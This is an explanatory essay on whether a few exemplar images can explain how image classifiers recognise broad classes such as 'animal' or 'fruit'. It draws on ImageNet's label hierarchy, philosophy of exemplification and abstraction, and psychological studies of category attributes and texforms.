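# Whether Explanations of Image Classifiers Can Capture Broad, Varied Classes Such as Animal or Fruit

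## What it means to explain a broad image class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "strawberry" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures, so nobody writes down the rule they use to sort. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs understandable, have built many methods for explaining what a classifier responds to. Many of these methods show people a few informative images.

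Suppose a classifier has labelled several thousand photographs "fruit", and someone who wants to know what it responds to is shown six of them: a strawberry, a pineapple, a banana, a lemon, a fig and a pomegranate cut in half. The viewer might guess that the classifier responds to bright colour or to leaves at the edge of the frame, or might simply rely on knowing what fruit is. With any of these guesses, the viewer could predict the label "fruit" for a seventh photograph, of a peach on a branch, but the predictions would differ for an acorn. Can a handful of images ever explain a class this varied, or does it take another kind of explanation, such as a list of the properties to which the classifier responds?

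*Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, by the philosopher Sara Mann (*AI & Society*, 2025), recommends explaining classifiers with "exemplars", examples designed or chosen so that their relevant features are hard to mistake. Mann suggests in one sentence that even several exemplars may not be enough to explain some things, such as the criteria for "large and heterogeneous target classes like 'animal' or 'fruit'", but offers no argument or experiment to support this.

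This remains a conjecture, but evidence can bear on it. On Mann's account, a person who understands why a classifier puts images into a class can also judge whether a new image belongs there. A researcher can therefore show people an explanation, ask them to predict the classifier's output on new photographs, such as one of the acorn, and count the correct answers.

### Inside a classifier

A neural network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel, and passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and then applies a simple step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The numbers a layer produces for an image are called that layer's activity, and a component that produces one of them is called a unit. The last layer produces one score for each label on the list, and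 the network assigns the image the label with the highest score.

To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. No one gives the network a definition of fruit. It learns whatever features separate the pictures labelled fruit from the rest, and these may be features that no botanist or greengrocer would mention.

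### Where a label such as "animal" comes from

Much of the research on image classifiers relies on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs gathered from the web. Its labels come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges the synsets from general to specific. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of "chair", which is directly beneath "furniture". In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets. Most classifiers learn from only the 1,000 classes used in a yearly competition, which the organisers picked so that no class would be above another in the hierarchy. A list that contains "leopard" is therefore not supposed to contain "animal" as well, so anyone who wants the broad label has to build it.

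Psychologists call the level at which people usually name things, such as dog, apple or chair, the basic level. Broad classes such as animal, fruit and furniture lie above it and group many visibly different kinds of thing. Psychologists call these superordinate categories. Many of ImageNet's thousand labels lie below the basic level, and *L-WISE* (2024) had to merge 118 of them to get a single "dog" class. An "animal" label built from ImageNet has to cover 398 classes, according to Luccioni and Rolnick's count in *Bugs in the Data* (2022). Of these, 127 are domestic breeds, and the wild ones include 93 classes of mammals, 57 of birds, 60 of invertebrates and 16 of fish.

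One way to build a classifier for a broad class is to train a network on the broad question directly. In *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, Jérémie and Perrinet (2022) used WordNet, which links "German shepherd" to "dog" and then to "animal", to find every ImageNet class that falls under "animal". They collected photographs from these classes and an equal number from the other classes. They then took VGG 16, a network already trained on the thousand narrow labels, and replaced its thousand-output last layer with a layer that has a single output, the probability that the picture shows an animal. In the basic version they retrained only this last layer. The network still relied on the features it had learned for distinguishing narrow classes, such as terriers and spaniels, and the retraining changed only how it combined those features to recognize an animal.

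Merging narrow classes into a broad one is the more common approach, and it can happen before or after training. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) pooled the photographs of several ImageNet classes under one broad label, then trained networks on the pooled classes. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly labels each ImageNet photograph with whichever of 55 general terms, such as plant, tool and vehicle, stand above its class in WordNet. Merging after training regroups the network's answers without changing the network. *AspectCLIP* (2026) scores broad classification this way, counting "tiger" as a correct answer for a lion because both fall under "big cats". A network whose answers are merged afterwards has no output for "animal". The label is a rule outside the network that accepts any of several hundred narrower answers, so a complete explanation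 of it would begin with a list of those answers.

The remaining option is to name the broad class in words. A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that an image and a sentence that fits it produce similar lists of numbers. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to write "a photo of" followed by each candidate name, compare each sentence with the image, and pick the closest. A user can include "animal" among the candidate names.

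Models differ in how well they recognize broad classes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added to ImageNet's thousand labels the 820 broader ones above them in the hierarchy, so that a leopard also counted as a big cat, a feline, a mammal and an animal. For each broad label, the study scored images in two ways, by their match to the broad word and by their best match to any of the narrower words under it. It then compared the two methods by mean average precision, which reaches 100 when every true member of a class ranks above every other image. The larger of two CLIP models scored 33.64 with the broad words and 72.25 with the narrow ones. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to training captions, in which people tend to use the specific word. The gap was only three points for a model trained on ImageNet's fuller hierarchy,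 which includes broad terms as labels.

These are older models, and not all models share the weakness. *Finer* (2024) tested vision-language models that answer questions in words and found the opposite pattern, with scores that often reached 100% on superordinate categories and fell sharply on fine-grained ones. This difference matters for explanation because two classifiers can label the same photograph "animal" through different computations. If one uses what it has learned about the word "animal" and the other picks the label because "leopard" matched well, an explanation that is correct for the first may be false for the second.

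### Explaining a photograph and explaining a class

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, make the usual distinction between local explanations, which concern one decision, and global explanations, which concern the classifier's general behaviour. Mann's remark is about global explanations. Learning that the green cap mattered in one picture of a strawberry doesn't show whether the classifier needs a green cap to recognise strawberries, or how it recognises bananas.

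The breadth of a label is separate from the range of images an explanation covers, though the two are easily confused. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why dog?" are different questions about the same photograph. The texture of the fur may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog rather than a cat. Even so, answering "Why dog?" for one husky explains only that husky's classification. To explain the class, a method has to produce an explanation that also applies to dogs it has not been shown.

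The simplest methods choose real photographs. Some retrieve the training images most similar to a given picture, while others select prototypes, which are images meant to represent a class or part of it. Poché and colleagues note that most prototype methods select images without using the classifier, so the prototypes summarise the data and may not show what the classifier does with them. They also describe how viewers can misinterpret good examples. For instance, a person shown two red, round objects may think the model relies on colour when it relies on shape.

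Highlighting methods produce saliency maps, which mark the areas of a picture that most influenced its label. These methods are local by design, explaining one picture at a time. The maps also don't show which feature of an area mattered, such as its colour, texture or outline.

A third family of methods generates images by altering the pixels of an artificial picture step by step until the activation of a chosen unit, or the score for a whole class, is as high as possible. This avoids many of the incidental details in real photographs, such as the kitchen table under a lemon, but with few constraints the pictures look dreamlike, with parts of several objects merged together.

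Explanation by concepts uses properties that people understand, such as "fur" or "striped", each tied to a pattern of activity in the network. For trees, Poché and colleagues suggest trunk, branch and leaf. Such a method might show that stripes raise the score for "zebra", and it could in principle list several properties for "animal" without requiring any one animal to have them all. Explanation by concepts overlaps with explanation by examples, because a concept that nobody has named is usually shown as a set of image patches, which the viewer must interpret as examples.

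### What belongs in the class and what gets the label

All these methods are meant to identify the classification criterion, which is whatever the classifier responds to when it assigns the label. Mann therefore treats the target class, the class whose assignment needs explaining, as a set of images rather than a set of objects. The criterion can differ from true membership for several reasons, and the first is that true membership is less obvious than it seems. WordNet defines *fruit* as "the ripened reproductive body of a seed plant", which includes acorns, olives and rose hips. The University of Colorado's *fruit-n; 2 Senses* assigns the same sense to an everyday remark about keeping a big bowl of fruit around. Santurkar and colleagues stress that WordNet sorts by meaning, so it groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". They rearranged the hierarchy by hand to reflect appearance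 more closely. Even so, one of their tasks trained networks on a "fruit" class of strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, then tested them on buckeyes, corn, ears and acorns. By WordNet's definition the correct label for the acorn is "fruit", but it would have been hard to tell that from the six photographs.

Wrong labels can also make the class a network learns differ from what the class name means. Luccioni and Rolnick had specialists check 13,450 ImageNet photographs of wild animals and found that 12.3% were mislabelled. Of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", 48 were wrong, and nearly all of those showed domestic ferrets. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that nearly a quarter of the training images for "tiger cat", which should show striped house cats, show tigers. A network trained on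 these pictures learns to include tigers in the "tiger cat" class.

Merging narrow classes into a broad one, however, removes most mistakes of this sort. A mislabelled domestic ferret or tiger is still an animal. The remaining errors cross the boundary of the broad class, such as the 1.4% of wildlife pictures in which Luccioni and Rolnick found stuffed toys and other imitations. Deliberate choices about the boundary also remain. Jérémie and Perrinet did not count people as animals, so a network that withholds the label from a portrait does what its makers intended, even though zoologists classify people as animals.

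Even perfectly accurate labels do not determine which criterion a network learns, because it can use any feature that correlates with them. Jérémie and Perrinet observe that animals tend to be absent from photographs of artefacts such as buildings, and they got better results by combining their animal detector with an artefact detector. A network could learn the same regularity on its own and rely on grass and sky to detect animals.

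The criterion for a broad class might take different forms. It might be one shared feature, perhaps something about skin or outline that most animals have and most objects lack. It might be a set of overlapping features, such as fur and eyes for a fox and eyes and scales for a lizard, with none common to all animals. It might be a separate detector for each subclass, as it necessarily is when people merge a network's answers afterwards. Or it might lie in the context. The animals are equally varied in every case, but an explanation might have to convey anything from a single feature to a long list. Mann infers from the variety of the members that the criterion is difficult to show, which follows only if the criterion is as varied as the animals.

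## The philosophical argument about what examples can show

Mann's doubt about "animal" and "fruit" is part of a longer argument about how people learn from examples. Mann takes the theory behind it from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose book *True Enough* (2017) defends scientific models that are strictly false. Elgin argues that such models give understanding when they highlight features they share with the world. Elgin calls this relation exemplification, a notion from Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968), which treats works of art as symbols that can teach people something.

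### How an example refers to its features

The standard example of exemplification is a tailor's swatch. In Goodman's formula, as given in *Art and Experience* (1996), a thing exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to the label for it. This is not a strict definition, but *Five Ways of (not) Defining Exemplification* argues that attempts to give one fail and that the notion is clear enough without one.

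Mann identifies five aspects of exemplification. The first is instantiation, which means that an example must have the feature it exemplifies. Elgin (2011) points out in *Making Manifest* that a piece of seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone tweed. People can agree to let a pencil stand for a robin, but they can't learn anything about robins from it unless it happens to have the red of a robin's breast. An example also needs reference, because many things have a feature without being examples of it. A photograph of a robin in a birch tree can be an example of "robin" in one setting and of "birch" in another. With image classifiers, the label usually determines which one the photograph exemplifies.

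An object also exemplifies only some of its properties. The tailor's swatch is square and frayed at the edges, but customers don't take it to show that the suit will be too. The makers of a paint card leave out nearly everything that could distract from the colour. Elgin contrasts the card with a nuclear reactor, which glows a distinctive, brilliant blue but would be a poor sample for choosing the colour of woodwork.

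The fourth aspect, typification, connects one example to many other things. In Elgin's definition, an example typifies a set when it exemplifies a property that all members of the set have and nothing else has. If a picture of a robin exemplifies a reddish breast and face, it typifies the set of all images with a reddish breast and face. That set may not include every image that a classifier labels "robin".

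The viewer must still interpret the example, which involves two questions. The first is which features the example exemplifies, and how specifically. The swatch might stand for herringbone in general or for this brown and blue herringbone. The second is how much of the class the example represents. Elgin describes a mining inspector who samples the air in a shaft to find out what gases are in the mine. A laboratory can measure the gases in the sample, but whether the sample represents the whole mine or only that depth depends on how the inspector took it. Elgin adds that an opinion poll certainly represents everyone who shares the opinions voiced, but that saying so is "true, safe, and uninformative". Similarly, a picture of a strawberry represents all the images that share its relevant features, but a viewer can't tell from the picture how many of the images labelled "fruit" share them.

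### Samples, exemplars and understanding

Mann uses this theory to say when an explanation of a classifier succeeds. On this account, people understand why images get a label when they grasp how the label depends on features of the image. Philosophers such as Hills and Woodward tie this grasp to an ability to reason about similar cases and about what would have happened if things had been different. A good example can give people this ability, because anyone who recognises which images it typifies can tell whether a new image is one of them.

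Not every example is good enough for this. Mann imagines someone trying to learn what a species of bird looks like. A photograph might show an atypical specimen surrounded by other birds the learner doesn't know. A drawing in a field guide shows a typical specimen, emphasises its characteristic marks, sometimes with small arrows, and leaves out the clutter. Mann calls examples like the photograph "samples" and examples like the drawing "exemplars". The difference is often one of degree and depends on what Elgin calls "stage setting", which is anything that makes an example less ambiguous. An ornithologist can set the stage by pointing at a robin's breast, placing the robin next to a red-breasted flycatcher, or choosing a bird whose marks are easy to see.

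Mann lists five desirable properties of exemplars. They should emphasise the relevant features, play down the irrelevant ones, and have a clear scope. For example, if a skin-cancer classifier learned mostly from pictures of light skin, people who see an exemplar of "melanoma" need to know that it may not hold for darker skin. Exemplars should also show the features that matter for the purpose at hand, and those features should be intelligible, so that people can find them in new images, even if the features have no names. Schubert and colleagues (2021) found units in a network that respond where fine detail gives way to coarse detail. Nobody consciously uses this transition to sort objects, but people can learn to see it.

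One objection to requiring intelligible features is that networks use features too alien for people to grasp. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a classifier give it an absurd label. Mann replies that the features may be less alien than they seem. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could predict a classifier's answers on such deceptive images if they chose from a short list of labels, and other researchers have found units that respond to familiar things such as snow, houses and ovens. Mann concedes that many units match no human concept. If the features are unintelligible, exemplars would fail, but so, probably, would every other kind of explanation, so this would be no reason to prefer concepts to examples.

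By these standards, most existing methods produce samples. Mann gives the highest ranking to artificial images that maximise the score for a class. Mann's doubt about "animal" and "fruit" applies to exemplars themselves, so the suspected problem would remain even if every example were well made.

### Why a broad class might defeat exemplars

Exemplars might fail for broad classes most obviously because animals differ in so many ways that a classifier might rely on more features than any manageable set of images could show. Mann grants that the same problem arises for robins, since networks exploit so many features that in many cases "even dozens of examples are not enough" to express them all. Mann still recommends exemplars for robins because understanding comes in degrees and a few images can show the most influential features. For example, three images can show that a robin's upperparts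 may be grey, olive or brown, which a single image can't. The number of features is therefore an objection to using exemplars for broad classes only if those classes need far more examples than narrow ones for an equally useful explanation.

Whether they do depends partly on what the explanation is for. Of the 398 ImageNet classes that Luccioni and Rolnick counted as animals, 220 are domestic breeds or wild mammals. If a classifier recognises nearly all of these by the same few features, a handful of exemplars could let viewers predict the label for more than half of the animal classes. That might be enough for someone whose photographs come from a farm, but not for someone counting beetles in traps. Unless the explanation makes clear that it covers only mammals, it could also mislead viewers, who may learn to look for fur and predict that a jellyfish will not get the label.

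Elgin's wider theory supports this tolerance of incomplete explanations. Elgin argues that an idealised model can be strictly false and still give insight, because an example can differ from what it represents in any respect that it does not exemplify. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) extends the point to LIME, a method that imitates a classifier's behaviour near one input with a much simpler model. Idealisation works when the omitted details matter little to the question. Omitting a feature from an explanation of the class "robin" may leave a few unusual photographs unexplained, but omitting one from an explanation of "animal" may leave out all the fish.

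A different difficulty arises if the members of the class have no relevant feature in common. By definition, an example typifies a set by exemplifying a property that all and only the set's members have. If the classifier uses no such property, no single example can typify the class. Anyone can invent a property that covers every member, such as "has feathers, or fins, or six legs", but nobody could see that property in a picture of a trout.

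Several examples can avoid this problem, since each can typify part of the class and together they can cover all of it. The number needed depends on how the features combine. If a classifier assigns "animal" whenever it detects any three of eight features, there are (8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56 sufficient combinations, and showing each in its own image would take 56 images. Eight images could show the features separately, but someone would have to explain in words that any three are enough.

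The words also matter because a viewer who sees six fruits under one label may well look for something they all share, and any six photographs share something, such as good lighting. If the classifier uses no common feature, any that the viewer settles on will be wrong. The stage setting therefore has to make clear that the examples are alternatives. Mann allows for verbal additions, and also mentions concept activation vectors, which researchers use to test how much a property they choose, such as stripes, affects a label. But if a sentence states the rule for combining the features, the exemplars are only part of the explanation.

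### Abstract features and the general triangle

It could also be that all animals share a feature the classifier uses, but that the feature is too abstract to picture. Elgin's theory seems to leave no room for this difficulty, because it allows examples of features at any level of generality, but more abstract features can be exemplified only with more help from outside the image, usually in words. In *Exemplification*, Elgin observes that a naturalist can point to a plant as an example of goldenrod, of an indigenous plant or of a particular colour. The plant looks the same each time, so the naturalist's companions must work out from the context which is meant. Elgin's main case is *Hemlock Hospice*, an installation of sculptures along a path through a stand of dying trees in the Harvard Forest. The title helped visitors see the trees as examples of hemlocks, of dying trees and of a threatened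 species. The last of these is very abstract, and few visitors would have seen it without the title.

Philosophers have long argued about whether a mind can represent a general kind of thing without picturing a particular one. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle has to cover right-angled and oblique triangles, equilateral and scalene ones, so it is "all and none of these at once" (quoted in Cameron Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic*, 2018). George Berkeley found this absurd and asked whether children had to have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies" before they could chat about sugar-plums and rattles. He still thought Locke's account of abstraction was the best there was, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*.

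Berkeley's alternative is that a particular idea becomes general by standing for all the others of its sort. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Berkeley's Principles* gives his example of a geometer who demonstrates how to cut a line into two equal parts. The geometer draws one line of a particular length, but the method works for every line. Mathematicians still reason this way. As Breckenridge and Magidor explain in *Arbitrary Reference*, they prove that an arbitrary triangle ABC has some property and conclude that all triangles have it.

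Berkeley's line is much like an exemplar, except that a geometer can check that no step of the proof used the line's length, while someone looking at a picture of a strawberry has no proof to check. Buckner raises two problems for Berkeley and for David Hume, who held a similar view: how people know that they have considered only the relevant aspects of an example, and how they know that their examples are varied enough to stand for the whole class. The second problem is manageable for triangles, because stretching, turning and skewing can change any triangle into any other, but no such operation changes a starfish into a heron.

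Buckner mentions Immanuel Kant's emphasis on "rules of synthesis", which generate a range of specific examples from a general category. Unlike a picture, a rule for triangles doesn't have to be right-angled and oblique at once. This suggests we could also explain a class by giving people the rule for producing or checking its members. "Any three of these eight features" is such a rule, and no single image could convey it.

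Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which are widely used to classify images, show that each of these positions is partly right. These networks alternate between filtering and pooling. Each filter responds to a feature, such as an edge, at a particular place and angle. A pooling unit then passes on only the strongest response from a group of neighbouring filters, so the next layer can detect an edge in roughly that place, whatever its exact position or angle. Over many layers the network combines edges into angles and angles into whole figures, and at each stage it becomes less sensitive to what Buckner calls nuisance variation, such as differences in size, position and rotation.

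The result can be described geometrically by treating every image as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. Similar images lie close together, and the images of a category occupy a region. At first the regions for different categories are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball, and the layers of the network gradually unfold them until a simple boundary can separate one from another. Buckner thinks this may be what Locke was struggling to describe. The region for "triangle" contains both right-angled and oblique triangles, but the region itself is not a triangle and has no angles. Buckner suggests that if anyone could picture it, it might resemble a Cubist painting by Picasso, with recognisable parts in no coherent arrangement.

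Buckner's central example is the chair. It was the hardest of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of 11,530 training and validation photographs, and by 2018 networks reached accuracies of 50 to 70% on it. Other networks could generate images of new chairs from different angles. But chair is a basic-level class, and Buckner claims success only for "mid-range abstract categories". Size, position and rotation vary in much the same way for chairs, cats and cups, so a network that learns to ignore them for one class benefits on the others. Starfish and herons differ from each other in other ways. Buckner defines one representation as more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the variation that a classifier must overcome in those tasks. When the task is to separate animals from everything else, differences between species become part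 of that variation. Buckner's account is compatible with a network that learns to ignore those differences, and also with one that keeps starfish and herons apart until the last layer and then classifies both as animals.

Mann considers an objection to exemplars that follows from this account. If a network's representation of robins omits size and pose, no picture can match it, because every picture shows a robin at some size and in some pose. Mann answers that a picture can help people understand the representation without matching it. A drawing that exemplifies "having a beak" must show the beak at some angle, but viewers can learn to disregard the angle. Ornithologists teach people about robins even though every picture of a robin shows a particular pose. Mann sees "no principled reason" why exemplars could not show abstract features, and adds that people may struggle to grasp such features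 without a concrete example.

This reply weakens Mann's conjecture. If it holds for abstract features generally, it also holds for any abstract feature that all animals share, so abstractness can't be the reason exemplars fail to convey "animal". A defender of the conjecture could answer that the beak is too easy a case, because viewers already know what a beak is and therefore what to disregard. They wouldn't know what to disregard with a nameless feature, such as some statistical regularity in the outlines of living things. Elgin, however, describes how people learn features that have no name. A choreographer demonstrates a movement too subtle to put into words, then a similar movement that is wrong. Two nearly identical images, only one of which the classifier labels "animal", could teach a viewer in the same way. Experiments would have to test whether a few such pairs are enough.

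Mann discusses an objection similar to Buckner's question about whether the examples are varied enough. The objection is that anyone who selects exemplars must already understand what the exemplars are supposed to explain. Mann replies that teachers use examples to pass on what they know, but researchers can also use them to find something out, as the mining inspector does with the air. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied about 10,000 units of a network and generated images that showed what each one responded to, without knowing the answers beforehand. This answers the objection for single units. Explaining "fruit" with six images is harder, because someone still has to know which of the many features matter most to the label, and whether six images cover them.

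### Which difficulties apply to which criterion

How serious these difficulties are depends on the criterion a classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises all animals by one shared feature, such as a crude face pattern of two dark spots above a third. Exemplars could show this pattern on a cat, an owl and a fish. The variety of animals would help people notice the pattern, because the pictures would have almost nothing else in common. Exemplars would work poorly only if the shared feature were too abstract for people to pick out.

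A class is harder to explain with examples if its members have overlapping features but none common to all, and harder still if those features are numerous. Ludwig Wittgenstein called this pattern of overlap family resemblance, and Buckner, following psychologists such as Eleanor Rosch, says that everyday categories have it. The psychologists' evidence is about people, however, and the number of features a network uses for "fruit" may differ from the number of attributes people can list. Exemplars could still show the features one at a time, but the viewer would also have to learn how the features combine and which matter most.

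The most exemplars are needed when the classifier has a separate detector for each subclass. If someone forms the label "animal" by merging ImageNet's narrow classes, a full set of exemplars needs at least 398 images, because the image for "goldfish" does not show what the "ostrich" detector responds to. Selecting prototypes shortens the set only where one image can represent several detectors. A list of names is much easier to take in. A viewer who knows about animals might need only one sentence saying that the label applies to anything the classifier recognises as some kind of animal. That sentence would mislead only where a detector's name does not match what it responds to, as with the "tiger cat" class, which includes tigers.

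None of these difficulties need arise when a classifier relies on context. If it assigns "animal" to pictures with grass and sky, its criterion is simple, common to the images and easy to photograph. But people may misinterpret the examples. Mann notes that people who see several pictures of robins will probably assume that the classifier is responding to the bird, even if it is responding to the background or a watermark. A photograph of a deer in a meadow would mislead them in the same way. A photograph of the meadow without the deer, which the classifier still labels "animal", would be a good exemplar.

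## Psychological experiments on what animals or fruits have in common

In the early 1970s, most theorists still assumed that all members of a category share defining features. Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance was the main alternative, but nobody had measured it in everyday categories. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) represent family resemblance as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each pair of letters is an item and each letter is an attribute.

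They chose six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, from very typical ones such as oranges to marginal ones such as olives. Each of 400 psychology students received six names, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two judges then deleted attributes that were plainly false and added those that were plainly true of an item but that students had listed only for other members of its category.

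In four of the categories, a single attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. For fruit it was "you eat it", which is also true of foods that aren't fruit, such as bread. A network trained only on photographs cannot use this attribute directly, and at most can pick up visible signs of eating, such as bowls and plates.

Rosch and Mervis also gave each item a family resemblance score. An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, and an item's score is the sum of its attributes' weights. In the example with letters, A and E each appear in one item, and B, C and D each appear in two, so AB and DE score 3 while BC and CD score 4. The scores closely matched other people's ratings of how typical each item was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 across the six categories.

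The five most typical fruits (orange, apple, banana, peach and pear) had 16 attributes in common, and the five least typical (pomegranate, date, coconut, tomato and olive) had none. When participants heard about the results, most insisted that the members of each category must share many attributes, even when they could not think of one that every member had. Rosch and Mervis suspected that the participants were thinking only of the most typical members. An explanation of "fruit" that uses a few typical photographs could easily give the same false impression that all fruits share many attributes.

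A class whose members have no attributes in common doesn't necessarily need a long criterion. Rosch and Mervis relate their score to "cue validity", which is how often a cue occurs with a category divided by how often it occurs in all the categories being compared. "You eat it" applies to every fruit but has low validity if vegetables are among the alternatives. Feathers are a highly valid cue for "animal" even though most animals have none. A classifier doesn't need a universal feature if a few valid cues together cover most of the class, so the length of its criterion depends on how much of the class each cue covers.

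### Broad classes compared with narrower ones

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, asked 200 students to list attributes for names at three levels of generality, such as fruit, apple and Mackintosh apple. Twenty students saw each name, and the researchers kept the attributes that at least six of them listed. Seven judges then corrected the lists, making only changes they all agreed on. The table gives the corrected numbers of common attributes. The numbers for the two lower levels are averages across names.

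| Class | Broad name | Middle level | Narrowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For the first six classes, about seven in ten of the attributes that students listed for the broad name were functional, such as "fix things" for tools. *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984), which reanalysed the lists, gives the three attributes for fruit as "seeds", "sweet" and "you eat it". Lemons are not sweet, and Rosch and colleagues concede that the judges probably had typical members in mind. This may be why fruit has three common attributes in this experiment and only one in the earlier one. Of the three, only seeds can be seen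 in a photograph, and usually only if the fruit is cut open.

Rosch and colleagues had expected "tree", "fish" and "bird" to be broad classes, with maple, trout and sparrow at the basic level, but the students treated "bird" much as they treated "chair". Many of the 14 attributes of "bird" are visible, including feathers, wings and a beak. "Animal" may therefore be less varied than its number of species suggests. If a network groups birds as these students did, one exemplar might represent most of ImageNet's 57 classes of wild birds.

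The study left out "animal" because English speakers often use the word to mean "mammal". Tversky and Hemenway later asked 15 students to list attributes of animals and had ten others judge the lists. Most of the judges accepted "tail", "eyes", "moves", "living" and "eats". A still photograph can show the first two. Some animals, such as frogs, have no tail, but most animals that people photograph have eyes. *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* cites earlier work in which eyes, mouths and limbs were crucial for recognising animals at a glance, while colour mattered little.

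Other body parts distinguish kinds of animal more than they link them. Tversky and Hemenway collected attributes for 20 kinds of animal, including bees, snakes, turtles and 12 mammals. The median part belonged to only 2.5 of the 20 kinds, compared with 4 for attributes that were not parts. A network that recognised animals by their parts would need to recognise many different parts.

All these results depend on what people choose to write down. Tversky and Hemenway argue that people mention what distinguishes a thing from its likely alternatives, so nobody lists "cells" for a dog. People also can't list a visual property they have no word for. To check that the lists were not merely a product of memory, Rosch and colleagues had two people describe 20 actual or pictured examples of each of nine things, including apples, chairs and birds, and obtained nearly the same attributes. But this check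 also relied on words, and Rosch and Mervis suspected that separate, nameable attributes "may be an analytic myth".

### Averaging the outlines of animals

So Rosch and colleagues also compared shapes directly. They collected pictures of four kinds of thing in each of four broad classes, this time including "animal", represented by cats, dogs, fish and butterflies. They traced the outlines, adjusted them to the same size and orientation, and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines of the same kind overlapped more than outlines of different kinds from the same broad class.

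They then made averages by laying one outline over another and drawing a new line midway between the two. Twenty students saw 32 averages of two things of the same kind, such as two cats, and another 20 saw 32 averages of different kinds from one class, such as a cat and a butterfly. Both groups had to choose the right broad class from a list of eight, so guessing would give four correct answers on average. The first group got an average of 27 right and the second got 11. The second group scored above chance partly because one of the original objects was still recognisable in some outlines. When students could not name either object, they did no better than chance at choosing the class.

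Animals as different as cats and butterflies evidently have no common silhouette. They could still share other visual features, because a silhouette omits colour, texture and everything inside the edge, including the eyes. Averaging silhouettes also removes any local property of the edge, such as how sharply it bends, unless it occurs in the same place on both objects. Neural networks have access to all this information.

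### Animals in unrecognisable pictures

Later researchers looked for what animals share in their mid-level visual features, such as texture, curvature and coarse form, which are more complex than a single edge but simpler than a recognisable object. In *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) used a computer program to turn pictures of animals and objects into "texforms", which keep some of the original's texture and coarse form but lose its clear contours, so that people can't recognise a cat, for example.

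The ventral stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects, has regions that respond more to animals and others that respond more to inanimate objects. Long and colleagues found the same large-scale division in responses to texforms. Regions that responded more to animals also responded more to texforms made from pictures of animals, although the people in the scanner could not have named the animals.

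Texforms also affect behaviour. Long, Störmer and Alvarez, in *Mid-level perceptual features contain early cues to animacy*, found that people locate an animal faster among objects than among other animals, even when every picture is a texform. According to *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, the more curved a texform looked, the more likely people were to classify it as an animal. Curvature may be a simple, visible property that animals tend to share, though students listing attributes would be unlikely to mention it.

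People also seem to register the difference between animals and objects quickly. In *Mid-level Feature Differences Support Early Animacy and Object Size Distinctions*, Wang, Janini and Konkle (2022) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people who looked at 60 texforms and then at the 60 original pictures. For each moment after a picture appeared, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activity whether the picture came from an animal or an object, then tested it on new pictures. The classifier succeeded as early for texforms as for the originals. One trained only on responses to texforms also worked on responses to the originals, so both apparently produce the same signal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a 2019 experiment conflicts with theirs. Grootswagers and colleagues showed texforms in rapid succession and could detect the distinction only at the slowest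 rate, five pictures a second. Wang and colleagues paused after each picture, which avoids interference from the pictures before and after it.

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so it can succeed by using one strong feature that all animals share or dozens of weak ones, none of them present in every animal. Its success alone does not show which it used. *Perceiving animacy from shape* supports the second possibility. In this 2017 study, one group of people judged which broad class each of a set of unfamiliar objects seemed to belong to, and another rated the same objects on 22 mid-level features of shape. Animals generally scored high on symmetry, but it took a weighted combination of all 22 ratings to predict the perceived classes about as well as the true classes did. Of the four forms of criterion, this looks more like overlapping features than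 one shared feature.

### Whether mid-level features are enough

Other experiments suggest that curvature and texture explain only part of how people perceive animals. In a study described in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, researchers used round and elongated examples of both animals and tools to match the two groups' overall image statistics, and people still detected the animals faster. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen matched animals with inanimate objects of similar shape and still found brain regions that responded more strongly to one or the other.

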